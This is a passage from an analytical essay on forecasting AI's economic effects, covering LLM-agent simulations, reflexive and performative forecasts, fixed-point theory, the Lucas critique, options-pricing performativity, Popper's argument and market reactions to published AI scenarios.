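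Anthis and colleagues propose giving the models richer information about each person, such as interviews, and fine-tuning them on data from social science experiments. To reduce the models' tendency to please, researchers could ask a model to predict a person's behaviour as an expert would, instead of playing that person. They also want researchers to test simulations repeatedly as models improve, because a weakness found in one model may disappear in the next.

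Tests of digital twins offer partial support, but the interviews in those tests helped only with attitudes, not with decisions about real money. In a simulated economy, each wrong decision also changes the prices and wages that everyone else faces.

The case for using these simulations to explore possibilities is much stronger than for forecasting. For example, a simulation could suggest that a training subsidy might fail if workers expect the new jobs to disappear too. A researcher could then ask real workers whether they expect this. The simulation only has to suggest a possibility worth checking, so it can be useful even if its numbers are wrong.

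Researchers could also test whether such simulations are ready for more than this. They could put 100 real people in EconAgent's economy, give them the same monthly information as the simulated households and pay them according to how well they do. Halfway through, the researchers could introduce a machine that does some of the work, under rules that appear in no textbook. They could publish the simulation's predictions beforehand and, within weeks, compare them with the participants' total output, the differences between participants and each participant's response to the machine.

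## Forecasts that change what they predict

People in a real economy can read forecasts about themselves and act on them. For example, a forecast that AI will eliminate accounting jobs may put students off accounting, leaving fewer accountants to lose their jobs. Social scientists use the term reflexivity for cases where an outcome depends on what people believe or have been told about it. A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes it less accurate, and self-fulfilling if publishing it makes it come true. The World3 team wanted its warning of collapse to be self-defeating.

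### Morgenstern's case against public forecasts

In a 1928 book, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible in principle. Some of his reasons were unrelated to reflexivity. According to the blog post *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), he thought economic data were too few and too dissimilar to support statistical conclusions.

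Morgenstern's other argument was that people's reactions to a public forecast could set off an endless regress. His example was Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes travels to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out too, which makes Dover the better choice again, and the reasoning never ends.

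Ludwig von Mises gave a business example in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*. If people hear in May that a boom will last until a crash in December, they will try to sell before then, and the boom will end early.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Morgenstern's argument has a gap, because a forecaster can take the reaction into account before publishing. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls from the same year, proved that a correct public forecast exists under fairly general conditions. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes the problem as

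*p* = *R*(*P*),

where *P* is the published forecast, *p* is the outcome and *R* describes how the outcome depends on the forecast. A correct forecast is a fixed point, a value of *P* for which *R*(*P*) = *P*.

Suppose that unemployment among office workers will be 12 percent in 2030 if no one publishes a forecast. Suppose also that each percentage point in a published forecast leads enough people to retrain to lower the actual rate by half a point. If the forecast is *P* percent, the actual rate will then be *R*(*P*) = 12 − 0.5*P* percent. If a forecaster publishes 12 percent, the actual rate will be 6 percent. But a forecast of 8 percent will lower the rate by 4 points, from 12 to 8, and so will be correct.

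A forecaster who doesn't know *R* might look for this number by trial and error, each time publishing the outcome that the last forecast produced. The table shows the results for this mild response and two others. In the strong response, each point of the forecast lowers unemployment by 2 points, though never below zero. In the sudden response, the government starts a large training programme if the forecast is 10 percent or more, which cuts unemployment from 12 to 6 percent.

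| Forecast (%) | Mild response | Strong response | Sudden response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| 2nd | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 3rd | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| 4th | 7.5 | 0 | 6 |
| 5th | 8.25 | 12 | 12 |
| 6th | 7.9 | 0 | 6 |
| Correct forecast | 8 | 4 | none |

With the mild response, the revised forecasts converge on 8 percent. With the strong response, a correct forecast exists, but each revision moves the forecast further from it, even when the first forecast is off by only one point. With the sudden response, no correct forecast exists, because any forecast below 10 percent leads to 12 percent unemployment and any forecast of 10 percent or more leads to 6 percent.

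The 1954 proofs require that the outcome stays within limits and responds to the forecast without jumps. Unemployment, for example, lies between 0 and 100 percent. If the forecast is 0, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and if the forecast is 100, the outcome can't be higher. If the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, the two must be equal at some point in that range. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used a more general theorem from topology that also covers several linked quantities, such as wages and employment. Real unemployment moves in steps of one person, which cause only a tiny error, but a law that takes effect at a threshold can cause a large error.

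Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani were too optimistic in concluding that the main difficulty is making a correct private forecast rather than publishing it. To publish a correct forecast, the forecaster has to know *R*, including how many people will believe the forecast. If only half as many people act on it as expected, the correct forecast in the mild case is 9.6 percent unemployment instead of 8, and publishing 8 would produce 10.

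Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled markets under uncertainty and found that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Together, these results refute the claim that a correct public forecast is always impossible, but they don't show that anyone can find one.

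### The Lucas critique

Economists know a related problem as the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that a model fitted to past behaviour can mislead a government about a new policy, because people change their behaviour once they understand the policy.

The main example was the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In the decades after the Second World War, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, and many models implied that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas explained the pattern differently. A bakery that sees the price of bread rise can't tell at once whether customers want more bread or all prices are rising, so it bakes more in case demand has grown. Inflation therefore raises output only when it is higher than people expected.

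In a simple version with made-up numbers,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

If people have always expected 2 percent inflation, the data will fit the rule "unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation" perfectly. The table shows how this rule fails when the government aims for 6 percent inflation.

| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment by the fitted rule | Actual unemployment |
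|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year in the past | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Boom year in the past | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| New policy, first year | 6% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| New policy, once people expect it | 6% | 6% | 3% | 5% |

The policy works at first, but then the country has high inflation and no less unemployment. Lucas wrote that models of this kind had roughly forecast the early phase of that period's inflation, but not the later worsening of the trade-off. In Lucas's theory, the 0.5 isn't constant either. When the general price level becomes more erratic, a bakery has less reason to take a higher bread price as a sign of higher demand, so it responds less.

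The models made good short-term forecasts, but Lucas argued that this was no evidence that they could be used to compare policies. The same reasoning applies to the agent-based model of Austria. Even an excellent record over three years would not show that it could correctly predict the effects of a robot tax.

Lucas showed how large the error can be by comparing an equipment tax credit that firms expect to be permanent with one that comes and goes. Firms rush to use a temporary credit before it ends, so in the most extreme case, switching it on raises investment about seven times as much as a permanent one would. If the credit is usually off for five years and on for one, the factor is about 4.5, though Lucas thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce it. A government that used a one-year trial to estimate the effect of permanent retraining grants could make the same mistake.

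### How much the critique matters in practice

For a long time, economists cited the Lucas critique far more often than they tested it. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) searched the articles that cited Lucas and found virtually no evidence that confirmed the critique. Their own test, on the demand for money in Britain, found evidence against it.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, looked for the reason by simulating an economy in which people look ahead and the central bank changes its rule for setting interest rates by about as much as the US Federal Reserve had done. The critique is true in this economy by construction. Rudebusch then used the simulated data to fit a model that ignores expectations. The model's parameters were very stable, because the changes in policy were too small, and their effects on behaviour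 too weak, to shift them much.

*The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (2009) describes a similar experiment with a different result. In its simulations, changes in the central bank's rule also altered the size of the unexplained shocks. When the researchers accounted for this, the critique did matter. So a test that finds stable parameters may be too weak to detect the change.

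On balance, the critique seems to weaken models of ordinary interest-rate policy modestly. This offers limited reassurance about models of AI, because those experiments covered changes of the size the Federal Reserve has made. Giving every displaced worker an income, or taxing AI heavily enough to slow its spread, would be a much larger change. The links between occupations in the American labour-market model, for example, come from the job changes of workers who had no such income.

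### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers encountered this problem in systems that make predictions about individual people. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that considers a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. They call such predictions performative. The bank usually retrains its model on the latest data, but the new model changes borrowers' behaviour again.

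A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. In the unemployment example, the forecast of 8 percent is stable. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* measures how much the outcomes change when the model changes. The other two numbers describe the formula that scores the model's errors. Its graph must be a smooth bowl with one lowest point. *γ* is the bowl's minimum curvature, and *β* limits how quickly its slope can change.

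For a forecast of one number scored by its squared error, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the outcome has to move by less than one point for each point the forecast moves. The mild response meets this condition because it moves the outcome by half a point, and each revision halves the remaining error. The strong response moves the outcome by two points, so it doesn't meet the condition. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions doesn't hold.

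Revising forecasts in smaller steps can help. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a method that slows down retraining to prevent large jumps. If the forecaster facing the strong response moves each new forecast only a quarter of the way toward the last outcome, the forecasts go from 5 to 4.25 to 4.06 and settle at 4. Smaller steps don't help with the sudden response, because it has no correct forecast.

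Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, found a partial solution to the problem of sudden responses, which is to choose the forecast partly at random. For example, the forecaster could publish 10 percent one third of the time and 9.9 percent otherwise. Unemployment would then be 6 percent in a third of cases and 12 percent in the rest, averaging 10 percent, which is almost exactly the average forecast. But each forecast would miss by 2 to 4 points, and being right on average would not help anyone because unemployment in 2030 will have only one value.

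Perdomo also showed that a forecast can match the outcomes on average and still be useless. Suppose investors fund planned chip factories in proportion to each one's published chance of opening. If a forecaster gives every factory a 50 percent chance, half open. The forecasts are correct on average but don't help anyone tell which factories will open. If the forecaster gives every factory a 100 percent chance, they all open, and every forecast is right. A forecaster judged only on accuracy would have a reason to steer events towards whatever is easiest to predict, even if it is bad for people. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) makes a similar point about stability, giving examples in which the stable model is far worse than the best available one.

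These results suit lending better than long-range forecasts of AI, because a bank can retrain its model every month on thousands of borrowers. The theory also assumes that people always respond to the same model in the same way. But their response to a forecast about AI will probably change as AI improves and as they see whether earlier forecasts came true. There is also little evidence from real use. Perdomo and colleagues tested their method on real credit data, but they had to assume how borrowers would react.

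### Financial models that reshape markets

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a case in which a model changed the market it described. In 1973, the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a formula for the price of an option, which is the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. An options exchange opened in Chicago the same year, and at first its prices often differed a lot from the formula's. Traders then began to carry printed sheets of the formula's prices, buying options that were priced below them and selling those priced above, which moved market prices towards the formula's. By the mid-1980s, the two matched very closely.

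This doesn't prove that the formula made itself true. Trading also became cheaper and easier in those years, as the formula assumes, so prices might have moved closer to it anyway. MacKenzie's best evidence comes from the crash of October 1987. Many large investors were using a strategy derived from the same theory that required selling as prices fell, which probably made the crash worse. Since then, options that protect against a crash have cost more than the formula implies. MacKenzie called this effect counterperformativity, meaning that using a model makes it less accurate.

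The formula affected prices because traders with money used it every day and could act within seconds. No one uses a forecast of AI's effect on wages in 2040 that way, but traders do use forecasts of AI companies' profits that way, so those forecasts are the most likely to change what they predict.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, knew about reflexivity and called it the Oedipus effect, after the Greek king whose family brought about a prophecy by trying to escape it. But Popper's main argument against predicting history, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), doesn't depend on anyone hearing the prediction. It has three steps:

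1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore, no one can predict the future course of history.

The second step relies on the idea that people can't know in advance what they will discover, because anyone who could state next year's discovery in full would already have made it.

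One objection is that a forecaster often doesn't need to know the content of a discovery. Nobody in 2010 could describe every improvement that would make solar panels cheaper, but a simple rule based on past costs predicted the fall in price better than the large energy models did. GATE's equation for software efficiency also projects how fast algorithms improve without specifying the new algorithms. Another objection is that Popper's argument applies most convincingly to people predicting their own discoveries. An outsider who already knows the answer can predict that a student will find it.

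Popper also accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. The argument therefore counts against unconditional forecasts that depend on the details of an invention, but not against scenarios. Many forecasts of AI's effect on jobs are unconditional, and they depend on such details because employment depends on which tasks AI learns first and what new work people invent. Forecasters can't predict either one by extending a trend in computing power.

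### Responses to AI forecasts

The best-known possible case of an AI forecast affecting the economy is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which Citrini Research published in early 2026. In its scenario, AI agents quickly replace office workers, consumer spending collapses and the stock market falls by 38 percent. The headline of Bordoloi (2026), *A Citrini research blows the AI-doomsday bugle, crashes the market*, attributes a fall in share prices to the report.

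A fall in share prices after a report doesn't show that the report caused it, because other news reaches investors on the same day. A better test would compare companies that the report described as threatened with similar companies that it left out. If shares in the first group fell by 6 percent and those in the second by 4 percent, the report could plausibly account for about 2 percentage points of the fall. Even a clear effect would show only that investors took the scenario seriously, not that office workers will lose their jobs.

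Markets don't always fall after a warning. Edwards (2026), in *Global stocks move upward despite shock warning from Panmure Liberum*, reported in November that shares rose around the world after an investment bank advised selling all of them. This doesn't show that the advice had no effect, since shares might have risen more without it. It is still a useful contrast with the Citrini case, because people remember the warnings that seemed to work.

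Belief in the Citrini scenario could also partly prevent it. In the scenario, nothing stops the spiral of job cuts and falling spending, but Johnson (2026) argues in *Will Agentic AI Actually Crash the Global Economy in 2 Years?* that consumer spending makes up 68 to 70 percent of US GDP, so companies that lost customers would have less money and less reason to invest in AI. Investors who believed the scenario might cut funding for data centres before any jobs were lost, which would slow automation. But frightened households might also save more, which would bring forward the fall in spending. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

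Palacio-Vera's model helps sort such cases by distinguishing "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. A forecast can come true merely because trackers believe it. Hermits tend to make their own expectations wrong by acting on them, but in the model they learn from their mistakes, so the outcome stabilizes and becomes predictable.

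Many companies investing in AI are probably trackers, because a company that expects its rivals to build data centres may feel it has to build them too. A forecast of rapid growth can therefore attract some of the money that growth requires. If investors had believed GATE's planner, they would have bought far more chips. But that money can only buy chips and research. If AI then can't do the work, the forecast will be wrong, and investors will have lost more than they would have without the forecast.

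Career choice is closer to a hermit's problem, since a student benefits from entering a field that others avoid. It also involves a long delay, as students who start a degree in 2026 will look for work around 2030. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 study by Rothschild of a farm market with a similar delay, in which producers must decide how much to grow before they know the price. The swings in price died out when public forecasts were perfect, but the price never settled when they were imperfect. If a gloomy forecast drives too many students away from accounting, the resulting shortage could raise accountants' pay and make the forecast look wrong, even if AI did take over much of the work.

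Governments already respond to these models. Tennessee used the Iceberg Index in its AI planning, and banks and supervisors used a climate damage estimate that was later retracted. If Tennessee trains the workers the index rates as most exposed, fewer of them may lose their jobs, and later data could make the index look like a poor guide to risk.

Laws often produce the sudden kind of response, because a rule either applies or doesn't. A government could reduce this problem by increasing its help gradually as the forecast rises. In the example, the training programme could grow steadily from nothing at a forecast of 4 percent to full size at 16 percent. A forecast of 9.3 percent would then be correct, and forecasters would reach it by repeatedly revising their forecast.

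Researchers can measure responses to forecasts directly by giving different people different forecasts. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* describes a survey experiment in which voters who learned that a party was gaining in the polls were more likely to vote for it, with no sign of extra sympathy for losing parties. A similar experiment could show some workers a published forecast of 12 percent unemployment in their occupation and others a published forecast of 6 percent, then record who enrols in a retraining course. This would show how individuals respond, but not what happens when everyone sees the same forecast and the retrained workers compete for the same vacancies.

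For now, people's reactions to job forecasts probably cause less error in them than uncertainty about AI itself. In the Anthropic Institute model, unemployment in 2030 is 3.9 percent in the modest scenario and 11.9 percent in the extreme one, a gap of 8 points. If publicity about the extreme scenario led people to avoid a tenth of the extra unemployment, the rate would be 0.8 points lower. Most workers also never see any particular forecast, and those who follow the subject see several that disagree.

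### Giving simulated people the forecast

A modeller can include reflexivity by letting the simulated people see the forecast. The modeller would run the program with a forecast of 12 percent unemployment, then 11 percent, and so on. The results would trace out *R*, and the modeller would look for a forecast that matches the outcome it produces.

Many DSGE models do something similar automatically because they assume rational expectations, meaning that households and firms expect what the model itself predicts. This guarantees that the forecast and the behaviour are consistent, but it requires assuming that everyone knows the model and believes it. In the Austrian agent-based model, firms and households extend past trends, so a published forecast would have no effect unless the modeller added a rule for it.

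Language-model agents make the first step easy because the researcher can add the forecast to each agent's prompt. Testing every whole number from 0 to 12 percent, 30 times each, would take 390 runs. At $5 for a run with 100 agents and a small model, that would cost about $2,000. But the results might not resemble people's reactions, and Ye and colleagues found that they can depend heavily on the prompt's format. If reformatting the prompt moves the fixed point, the fixed point is not a usable forecast. The model's training data may also include accounts of famous forecasts and how people reacted to them.

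To do this properly, the modeller would have to know several things that nobody has measured well:

- how many people will hear the forecast, and how many will believe it
- what they will do about it, and how long that takes
- what they think other people will do
- whether the government will respond, and at what level of forecast unemployment
- which competing forecasts they will see

Errors in these numbers can matter more than errors in the rest of the model. Suppose the model correctly estimates that unemployment would reach 12 percent without a published forecast. If the modeller assumes the mild response, in which each point of forecast unemployment lowers actual unemployment by half a point, the published forecast will be 8 percent. If the true response is a fifth of a point, unemployment will be 10.4 percent.

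Such errors would be easier to diagnose if forecasters also published the response they assumed. A forecaster could state, before 2030, that unemployment will be 12 percent if nobody retrains because of the forecast and 8 percent if 4 percent of workers do. Enrolment records would then help show whether an error came from predicting AI's effects or from predicting people's response. Without such a statement, a forecaster who predicted 12 percent and saw 8 could always claim that the warning had worked.
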